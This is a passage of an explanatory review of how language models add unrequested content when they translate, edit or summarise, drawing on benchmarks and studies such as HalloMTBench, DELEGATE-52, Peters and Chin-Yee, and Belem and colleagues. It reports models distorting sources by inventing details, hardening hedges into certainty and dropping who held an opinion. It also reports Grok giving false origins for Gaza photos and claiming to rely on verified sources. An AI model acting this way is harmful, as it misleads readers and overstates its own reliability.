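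A model's total error count in HalloMTBench is a poor guide to how often it invents facts, because the benchmark also counts repetition, untranslated text and output in the wrong language. The mix of errors varied greatly by model. Invented additions made up 68.8% of the confirmed errors from Qwen3-Max, while output in the wrong language made up 69.2% of those from GPT-4o-mini.

Wu and colleagues then gave 17 models the English sentences that had led to these errors. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on 33.2% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 33.5% and GPT-4o on 33.6%. Most of the others were between 33.6% and 58%, and a small translation model, Seed-X-PPO-7B, reached 84%. Every sentence in the test had already caused at least one model to fail, so these rates don't show how often ordinary translations contain hallucinations. They also cover all four kinds of error, not just additions. All of the models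 are now old.

The prompt in this test included an instruction to provide only the translation. Briakou and colleagues found that this kind of instruction reduces commentary, but it evidently doesn't prevent hallucinations in general.

Later data from *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) may show what the judges missed. Professional translators marked the hallucinated passages in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs.

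### Revisions that change an essay's argument

Editing is less clear-cut than translation because some revisions legitimately add material, though a request to correct the grammar doesn't call for any. *RLDE* (2026) compares GPT-4, now a very old model, with an editing program limited to a fixed set of small changes. GPT-4 made unnecessary edits at a rate of 22.1%, against 12.4% for the restricted program, and scored lower on preserving meaning (4.5 out of 5 against 4.9). Even so, GPT-4 scored higher for overall quality.

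*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received expert comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and asked for five kinds of revision, including one making only the minimum necessary edits and one correcting grammar without changing content.

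The researchers measured changes in meaning with an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers reduced these to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most, then drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, pointed mostly the same way and ended in a region with no human essays. The shifts were largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay, but were still large when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

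A long arrow does not show that the model added anything false. Embeddings also shift when text is reworded or deleted, and the models did both. In the minimal edits, adjectives rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%, so much of the shift may reflect a move from personal to formal prose. In a general revision of another essay, GPT-5 mini replaced a student's four objections to self-driving cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect. This seriously misrepresents the balance of the student's arguments, mainly through deletion.

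A small false addition, however, may barely move a text's point in the embedding space. Replacing 4 mmHg with 12 in a long report changes one number among hundreds of words. Vasileva and Sim tried an embedding score on their small additions to translations and found it inadequate for this reason. The arrows are good evidence that models revise more heavily than students do, but someone has to read the essays to find false additions.

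One of the published examples contains an addition. A student had argued that a gradual introduction of self-driving cars would cause "lingering tension", and that America was perhaps not ready for them, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was supposed to correct the grammar, but it added that the tension would "last until production costs are reduced", an economic claim absent from the student's passage. It also reversed the student's reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, with a new condition attached, so the argument no longer makes sense.

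The expert's comments may have contributed to this. Such comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them with a request for grammar corrections had conflicting instructions. But the comments can't explain the shifts in general, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that including them helped limit the changes.

The accuracy of the claim about production costs matters less here than it would in a medical summary. Readers will take the claim as the student's opinion, but nothing in the passage suggests that the student held it. Abdulhai and colleagues show that a grammar edit can insert a claim, but they don't count how many revisions contain additions of this kind.

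### Damage over a long chain of edits

People increasingly give a model a whole document and ask for one change after another. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for this kind of work. It uses real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

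The difficulty is to measure damage without a correct version of every edited document. Laban and colleagues solve this by using edits that can be undone:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction, such as to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, it receives the result and the reverse instruction, which here is to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.
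3. A program compares the outcome with the original. If the model made no mistakes, the two should be equivalent.

Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. Each field has its own comparison program, because rewording can be harmless while changing a single digit is not. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot.

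| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The first three were the strongest of the 19 models tested, and they lost about 25 points on average. This is a drop in score, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25% of the content. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. The damage built up unevenly, mostly through single round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points (the "sudden large loss" in the table), so many documents stayed in good condition while others were badly damaged. Results also varied by field. Most models handled Python code almost without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields.

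Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which let a model change only the relevant part of a document. With the tools, scores after 20 interactions fell by another six points on average, and by three for GPT 5.4. The models often still wrote out whole files, which gave them a chance to alter every line. The set-up was basic, and a better one might well give better results.

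How much of the damage consists of additions is hard to say. Laban and colleagues divide it into deletion and corruption by counting elements, such as ledger entries, before and after. If *n* is the original count, *m* the final count and *s* the score on a scale from 0 to 1, then

coverage = min(*m*/*n*, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − *s*

A hypothetical ledger of 100 entries might come back with 95 and score 0.75. Coverage is then 0.95, so the formula attributes 0.05 of the loss to deletion and 0.20 to corruption. If the model instead dropped five entries and made up five others, the count would still be 100, and the formula would attribute the whole loss to corruption. If the model only added entries, coverage would be capped at 1, so any loss would again count as corruption. The corruption category therefore includes additions, altered numbers and replaced entries.

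By this measure, deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage from the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models mostly kept the right number of elements but got some of them wrong, which is harder for a user to notice than a shorter document. In a separate analysis, Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures and found that 35% were deletions. The other 65% included hallucinated and duplicated content, arithmetic mistakes, broken formatting and edits the model had failed to undo. They give no separate figure for hallucinations.

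The method can also miss additions. If a model inserts a comment during the first edit and drops it when reversing the edit, the final document won't contain it. The comparison program also misses additions in parts of the document it doesn't read. So DELEGATE-52 is good evidence that long chains of edits damage accurate documents, but weak evidence about how many false statements they add.

Newer models probably do better. The GPT family's score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, and labs have since released stronger models, though there appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 results for them. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark that also checks whether models preserve the rest of a document, still found that performance fell substantially on tasks that required keeping track of many steps.

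### Forms larger than the source

Some requests call for more text than the source can support. The GDELT Project's *Hallucinating Detail In Simple Summaries* shows this with Bison-32K, an early Google model. GDELT, which monitors news around the world, gave the model a made-up television transcript of two one-sentence stories. In one, Donald Trump announced that he was running for president again. In the other, Joe Biden was travelling to China the following week to discuss Ukraine. The prompt asked for a title, a description and a summary of each story.

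When a transcript is a single sentence, a title and a description already restate it twice, so a summary has little left to add. The model's titles and descriptions stayed close to the transcript, adding little more than the year 2024. Almost all the invented details were in the summaries. These added that Trump had made his announcement at Mar-a-Lago, his estate in Florida, and had promised to "save America", and that Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would also discuss trade and climate change when they met.

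Some of this is true, since Trump did launch his 2024 campaign at Mar-a-Lago. But Biden never made the trip, so the meeting described here didn't happen. Both summaries would look equally well informed to an editor who had only the transcript.

GDELT then told the model not to use any information beyond the transcript. The invented details remained, except that Trump now promised to "save our country". Setting the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in the model's choice of words, removed one slogan and little else. GDELT concludes that giving a model the facts doesn't stop it from drawing on its training, which fits the results. It didn't try a smaller form, such as a title alone, so the effect of the form is inferred from where the inventions appeared.

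Short sources were also a problem in translation. Wu and colleagues found the highest hallucination rate, about 0.24%, in texts of fewer than 50 characters. The rate was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. A translation has no empty fields to fill, so the more likely cause is lack of context.

In its most extreme test, GDELT kept the instructions but left out the transcript. Bison-32K still filled in the form with four stories, including one about a man in Florida who stole 100 golf balls from a driving range.

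## Claims that come out stronger or broader than the source

A rewrite can add content without adding a sentence. Changing a word or two is enough if it makes a claim stronger, and this can happen in three ways:

- The certainty rises, as when "the effect may persist" becomes "the effect will persist". Deleting "the minister argued that" also raises certainty, because it turns an opinion into a fact.
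- The scope widens, as when "some streams" becomes "all streams", or when a result about the participants in a trial becomes one about patients in general.
- The precision increases, as when a mineral that held "roughly 1.5 percent" water now holds "exactly 1.5 percent".

The same test works for all three. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a study of whether LLM judges notice such changes, suggests looking for a situation in which the source would be true and the rewrite false. If the mineral held 1.49 percent water, "roughly 1.5" would be true and "exactly 1.5" would be false. The test only compares the two claims, so it can be used without knowing how much water the mineral really holds.

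The table shows how the test applies to the invented sentence "In a 12-week trial of 212 adults, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo."

| Rewrite | Change | Fits the source but not the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug will lower your systolic pressure." | Certainty | The reader takes the drug and their pressure stays the same. |
| "In adults, the drug lowers systolic pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo." | Scope | The drug worked in these 212 people but does nothing for most other adults. |
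| "The drug lowered systolic pressure by exactly 4 mmHg more than placebo." | Precision | The difference was 3.8 mmHg, and the researchers rounded it. |

The first rewrite also extends the claim from the trial's participants to the reader. The source doesn't establish any of these stronger claims, so each rewrite adds something unverified, though it might turn out to be true. The drug may well work in most adults, for example.

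Reversing the test finds claims that have become weaker. "The drug may have lowered systolic pressure" could be true even if the drug did nothing, which the source rules out. A weaker claim can lead readers to dismiss a solid result, but it doesn't commit the original author to anything new.

### From "may" to "is"

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a sentence, using 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased both. They also rewrote the findings in the style of The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

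In one report, a radiologist gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray. When Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased the report, it presented COPD as the cause, so a patient reading the paraphrase would have seen a diagnosis that no doctor had made.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which sentence in each pair expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. The table gives the results as percentages of all rewrites for three large models and one small one, Claude Haiku 4.5.

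| Model | News style: more certain | News style: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |

Belem and colleagues conclude that most models raise certainty more often than they lower it. All four models did so on radiology, but GPT 5.4 lowered the certainty of science news twice as often as it raised it. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

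The percentages are rough because even a slight difference in certainty counts as a change, and people often disagree about such differences. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was about 0.25, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The judge model tracked the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a single annotator, but its judgments are still imprecise.

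Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases, while the share with lowered certainty stayed about the same. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for diagnostic uncertainty in clinical text, three models preserved the original level of uncertainty in only 34–46% of the findings they kept. The errors were almost always large, with hedged findings becoming definite ones.

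Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic erosion" and, in their paper's title, call it an error class beyond hallucination. Kaliutau cites their work as evidence that models shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text. Belem and colleagues likewise treat certainty as separate from factuality. This separation is useful because, if the patient in the X-ray example does have COPD, the paraphrase is true but still misreports what the radiologist concluded. A checker that looked only for invented facts might also miss the change, since both sentences mention the same disease and X-ray.

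### From the participants to everyone

The best-known study of scope is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts, drawn from a set of 200, and 600 summarised 100 full-length medical articles. Two experts coded each original and each summary as "generalised" if its results included at least one of the following:

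- a generic, meaning a present-tense claim about a whole category with no "some" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a claim about results in the present tense, where the past tense would confine it to the people studied
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed well with the others (0.79 to 0.95).

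Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the models were simply asked for a summary, 19 of Claude 2's summaries contained one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Most of the newer models generalised more than the older ones. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full-length articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The expert summaries did not generalise detectably more or less often than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert ones. Odds are the number of texts that generalise divided by the number that don't, so this doesn't mean that the models generalised nearly five times as often. If 25% of the expert summaries had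 generalised, for example, about 62% of the models' summaries would have.

The measure is also broad. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalisation equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. This is unsurprising, because generics and recommendations are normally in the present tense too. It also means a summary counts if it only changes the abstract's "reduced" to "reduces".

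Tense changes vary in importance. In one example, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The present tense makes the claim broader, but most readers would probably take the same message from both.

The other abstract reported on women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. Each additional favourable factor, such as a healthy habit, "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This makes healthy choices the cause of the lower risk, whereas the original wording leaves open that women with healthy habits have a lower risk for some other reason, such as higher income.

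Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, and they acknowledge that generalising is often necessary in science. Their results are strong evidence that many models broadened claims, but don't show how many of those claims were false.

### When the prompt asks for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion.

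| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalise more. Across the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of generalising, with a plausible range from an 11% increase to more than a tripling. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They say this is untested, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step prompt, which was chosen to improve accuracy but didn't forbid anything, also raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 68.

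In Belem and colleagues' tests, a general warning did not backfire. They told models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and finally one to preserve certainty. Together, the three instructions cut the share of news-style rewrites with changed certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. The first two reduced increases and decreases in certainty by about the same proportion, and only the third made them about equally common. This balance wouldn't help someone reading a single rewrite, which could still overstate or understate the source's certainty.

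*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) also found that specific instructions help. It covers 4,500 health summaries written for patients by three models. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty reduced errors of certainty for all three, and giving them retrieved explanations reduced the errors further. The errors fell even though the summaries came to contain more statements that needed a hedge. Naming the feature to preserve seems better than asking for accuracy in general.

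Setting the temperature to zero greatly reduced generalisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but led to more changes of certainty in Belem and colleagues' study. The two studies measured different things with different models, so neither result supports general advice about temperature.

### Do models inherit exaggeration from people?

People exaggerated research long before language models did. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the research papers they announced and with 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper, causal claims stronger than the paper's, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

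Causal claims were rated for strength on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" and "can increase cancer risk" are higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A text counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the paper's.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after a sound release |
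|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of only the relevant texts. For example, the 33% is out of the 182 releases about correlational research. The percentages also measure exaggeration relative to the papers, which may themselves contain exaggerated claims.

Sumner and colleagues found that most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, which scientists usually help to write. They caution that this is a correlation, since some papers may lead everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that fewer releases overstated causes after researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

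The models' training text probably includes many press releases and news stories, so they could have picked up the habit from them. Some of Belem and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When asked to write in the style of The New York Times, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model used phrases typical of science journalism and stronger verbs such as "discovered". They also changed the certainty of the findings far more often than when asked to paraphrase. Radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt, and the models changed radiology sentences less.

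But inheritance doesn't explain all of these changes. Models also changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific findings they were asked only to paraphrase, a task that doesn't call for a journalistic style. When Belem and colleagues had the same judge assess human-written news sentences about these findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44–75% of the models' news-style rewrites. The medical experts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study also generalised less than the models when summarising the same articles.

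Both comparisons suggest that models add to the exaggeration, but neither is ideal. The journalists had context and editorial aims that the models lacked, and the medical experts wrote for readers who would notice an overstatement. University press officers might be a closer match for a chatbot that tries to interest the public, but neither study tested them. Sumner and colleagues' percentages cannot be used for this comparison, because Sumner's team counted claims that went beyond the paper in specific ways, while Peters and Chin-Yee counted any switch to the present tense.

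A press release may already state a claim more strongly than the paper does. A chatbot asked to summarize the release will repeat that exaggeration even if it summarizes accurately, or it may exaggerate the claim further.

### Which qualifiers a simplification can drop

Simplifying a text means leaving things out, and a summary that kept every qualifier would be about as hard to read as the paper, so it may be unfair to count every lost qualifier as an error. An omission adds something the paper didn't say only when it makes a claim stronger rather than vaguer.

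In the blood-pressure sentence, replacing "by 4 mmHg more than placebo" with "slightly more than placebo" makes the claim vaguer. The new sentence is still true if the old one was, and a patient may not need the number. Removing "In a 12-week trial of 212 adults" and changing "lowered" to "lowers" makes the claim stronger, because it now covers people outside the trial and treatment that lasts for years.

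Dropping "roughly" from "roughly 1.5 percent" is a borderline case. Most readers assume a figure like 1.5 is rounded, so they will read both versions in much the same way. An engineer who needs the exact value might take 1.5 as exact, so the harm depends on how the reader uses the number.

Readers also differ in how they understand a generic such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics and found that their interpretations differed. A cardiologist probably knows which patients the statin trials included and can limit the claim to them, but someone who has just been prescribed a statin may assume that it applies to everyone.

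Hedges are among the easiest qualifiers to keep, because "may" is a short word that most readers know. In Belem and colleagues' study, four of five models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. In contrast, *Possible or Definite?* found that rewriting for patients preserved uncertainty less well than summarising for clinicians. Simplification can evidently remove hedges, but it doesn't have to. Belem and colleagues also found that the rewrites' shorter length did not fully explain why they sounded more certain.

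In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a trial tested the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. It concluded that the drug, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Leaving out the other medicines does little harm, since the trial included patients with and without them. Leaving out the 26 weeks matters more, because a doctor might expect the benefit to last. LLaMA 3.3 also added the word "safe", though the trial's conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, doesn't mention safety, and 26 weeks is too short to reveal harms that take years to appear.

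## Background and significance supplied by the model

A rewrite can repeat every claim in the source at its original strength and still add something around those claims. It might tell the reader whom the text is for, why a result matters, who holds an opinion or what led to an event. Additions of this kind are framing. An invented example, based once more on the blood-pressure trial, contains several:

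> In a landmark trial aimed at heart specialists, researchers worried about the side effects of older drugs found that the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo in 212 adults over 12 weeks.

Every number is right. The source doesn't mention heart specialists or older drugs, but someone could settle both points by asking the researchers. But people who agree on every fact about the trial could still disagree about whether to call it a "landmark".

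### Invented audiences and missing speakers

Reporters sometimes use language models to search large collections of documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports a test of three tools on this task. The test used 300 documents about the American legal battle over banning TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers.

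The tools were ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that retrieves passages from a user's documents and attaches citations to its answers. Each tool answered the same five questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so there were 40 answers in total. The broadest question asked for the "most dominant arguments" for a ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with page numbers for the testimony. One of the researchers read the answers sentence by sentence and marked the hallucinations.

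| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 40% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 13% | 3 |

Overall, 12 of the 40 answers (30%) had at least one hallucination. The paper gives conflicting numbers of answers for two of the tools. The methods section lists 10 for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, while the results section lists 15 and 10. Other figures suggest that the methods section is right. Hagar and colleagues report that five hallucinations made up 14% of the total, so there were about 36. The averages in the table add up to 36 if Gemini had six flawed answers and ChatGPT four, but only to 31 if those numbers are swapped. Both tools have a rate of 40% in either case, because 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 are the same proportion.

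Most of the hallucinations were framing, and they followed two patterns. In the first, a tool described a document's purpose or audience without basis in the text. For example, it might call an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners". Many such descriptions are probably true, since lawyers and judges are the usual readers of court filings. Hagar and colleagues counted them because a journalist needs a source for every claim, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often the tools made false statements.

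They call the second pattern attribution drift, in which an opinion is stated as fact without saying whose it is. A senator's view from a hearing became an uncontested claim about TikTok's dangers, and worries that a news article had quoted from a source became the tool's own assertions. Dropping the speaker makes a claim sound more certain and also hides information that a reporter needs. A senator may have seen classified evidence or may be repeating a talking point, and a reporter who doesn't know the claim came from a senator can't ask which. Hedging didn't always help, because some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who held the view.

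Attribution drift is probably most harmful in summaries of legal documents. A court's judgment normally sets out both sides' arguments, including those the court rejects. If a summary drops the names of the parties, a rejected argument can read like a finding of the court.

In one of the five worst hallucinations, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as a reciprocal measure by American lawmakers in response to Chinese policy. The document it cited did not contain this explanation, though the idea is plausible because China blocks Facebook, YouTube and other American platforms. ChatGPT therefore misreported the document, and its claim about the lawmakers' motive is unverified. A journalist who repeated the claim could be attributing to them a reason they never gave.

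Hagar and colleagues conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". This is a little too strong for their own data, which include a wrongly expanded acronym and several made-up quotations, a serious kind of invented fact in journalism. They also graded half of the hallucinations as "moderate", which the scheme they borrowed defines as clearly false but plausible. But that scheme had no category for unsupported interpretation, and nearly all the hallucinations ended up under "miscellaneous", so it is hard to tell how many of the 36 were untrue.

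The study covers one topic and relies on one annotator, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these 2025 products. NotebookLM's lead is also uncertain. If all three tools were equally prone to hallucinate, NotebookLM would still have produced two or fewer of the 12 flawed answers about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional. The questions may also have prompted some framing. One asked the tools to summarise the discussion from the "top 5 comprehensive documents", which requires judging what kind of document each one is.

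### A wrong origin for a real photograph

Framing can also be plainly false. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), an AFP story published by Arab News, reports that in August 2025 users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, where a photograph of a starving girl came from. AFP photojournalist Omar al-Qattaa had photographed the girl, nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. Grok replied that the picture showed a Yemeni child in 2018. When users objected, it said that it relied on verified sources, according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI chatbot Grok misidentifies Gaza famine photo as Yemen*.

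The source in this case was a genuine photograph, to which Grok added the wrong country and year. A photograph of Yemen in 2018 is not evidence of hunger in Gaza in 2025, so these details changed what the picture could be used to show. They also implied that whoever had posted it as a picture of Gaza was mistaken or lying.

The German broadcaster DW checked a reply in which Grok made that accusation openly. The reply was about a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza. Grok dated the picture to 10 August 2014, placed it near Mount Sinjar in Iraq and identified the girl as a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State. It added that the picture was not from Gaza, "despite recent misattributions". The exact day and place make the answer sound as if Grok had looked the picture up.

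False origins of this kind spread beyond the conversation. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* (Atkinson, 2025), a fact check by the Australian news agency AAP, examined another set of pictures, which Jehad Alshrafi took in Gaza for the Associated Press in July 2025. Social media users claimed that the pictures came from Yemen in 2016, and Atkinson traced this claim to Grok's replies.

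Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that Grok has strong biases in line with Musk's politics. Bias may play a part, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The Sun Malaysia reports that Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, also said the photograph of Mariam Dawwas was from Yemen. Pictures of the famine in Yemen appeared in the press worldwide, so both models may have matched an unfamiliar photograph to a familiar caption. A model may have added North Korea to the Dutch translation about ballistic missiles in much the same way.

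In the version of the story in Al-Monitor (2025), Diesbach also described a more typical answer to such a question. The chatbot might reply that the photograph could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. This answer would be less satisfying for the person asking, but true.

Grok was still making such mistakes in 2026. *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, found that it misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv and repeatedly labelled a real photograph of the scene AI-generated. These cases show how much damage a single false detail about origin can do to accurate material, but not how often a rewrite invents a place or date, because recognising a picture is a different skill from rewriting a text.

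### Importance that no source mentions

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists patterns that volunteer editors have noticed in suspected AI text on the site. One of the first is inflated significance, where a sentence reports an ordinary fact and then says that it reflects or contributes to something larger. The examples below come from real articles and drafts.

| Subject | Fact stated | Significance added | Problem |
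|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Institute of Catalonia | It dates from 1989 | "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain" | An opinion, with no sign of whose |
| Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines | Its name is a Spanish form of "Bakunutan" | The name highlights "the transformative power of unity" | A change of spelling is no evidence about unity |
| Goebel Goe II, a German aircraft engine | It had few uses | "contributes to the broader history of early aviation engineering" | True of every early aircraft engine |
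| The Original Pancake Kitchen, Adelaide | ABC News mentioned it in coverage of incidents nearby | This underscores "its role as a well-known late-night venue" | The cited reference did not exist |

Only the last row contains an invention that an editor could catch by looking it up. The other additions are opinions, non sequiturs or truisms. The Bacnotan sentence is the most misleading of them because it presents the town's name as proof of a history of resistance and unity.

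The guide's explanation is that models tend towards statements that would fit the widest range of subjects, and that text on the internet usually describes famous people in positive, important-sounding language. A model can thus turn the inventor of the first train-coupling device into "a revolutionary titan of industry", replacing the one fact that set the inventor apart with praise that would fit thousands of others. The explanation is plausible and comes from experienced editors, but they haven't tested it.

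According to the guide, newer chatbots praise more subtly and are more likely to credit their analysis to a named source. One that can search the web might write that the film critic Roger Ebert "highlighted the lasting influence" of a film, whether or not Ebert wrote anything like that. Here the model credits an opinion it generated to someone else, which is the reverse of the attribution drift in Hagar and colleagues' study, where the tools no longer credited opinions to the people who held them. A false credit is easier to prove, since anyone can read Ebert's review, but a reader who sees a critic's name has less reason to check.

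AI-written text can have the same problem even when its references are real. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Wikipedia volunteers who clean up AI text, describes an AI-written passage about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. The German and French publications it cited existed, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 by Wiki Education, a charity that trains new Wikipedia editors, reports that 178 of 3,078 new articles looked AI-written and that, when checked, their cited sources often failed to support the text.

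The guide is advice, not Wikipedia policy, and it warns that people write this way too. Its examples were picked to illustrate patterns, so the guide doesn't measure how common the patterns are. It is also usually unclear what the editor gave the model. Some passages may be rewrites of accurate text, and others may have had no source.

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia accepted a rule against AI-generated content on 20 March 2026, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. The earlier guideline had only barred editors from using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now also prohibits using them to rewrite existing articles, on the grounds that the resulting text often violates the site's core content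 policies. The rule was still in force in late October, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) appeared.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes two exceptions to the ban. One is for translating whole articles. The other lets editors ask a model for basic copy-edits to their own writing and use some of them after review, provided that the model adds no content of its own. Editors must still take care, because a model may do more than they asked and change the meaning. The copy-editing rule amounts to a ban on unrequested additions, even true ones. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia, where every statement should rest on a published source.

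### The Los Angeles Times and the Klan

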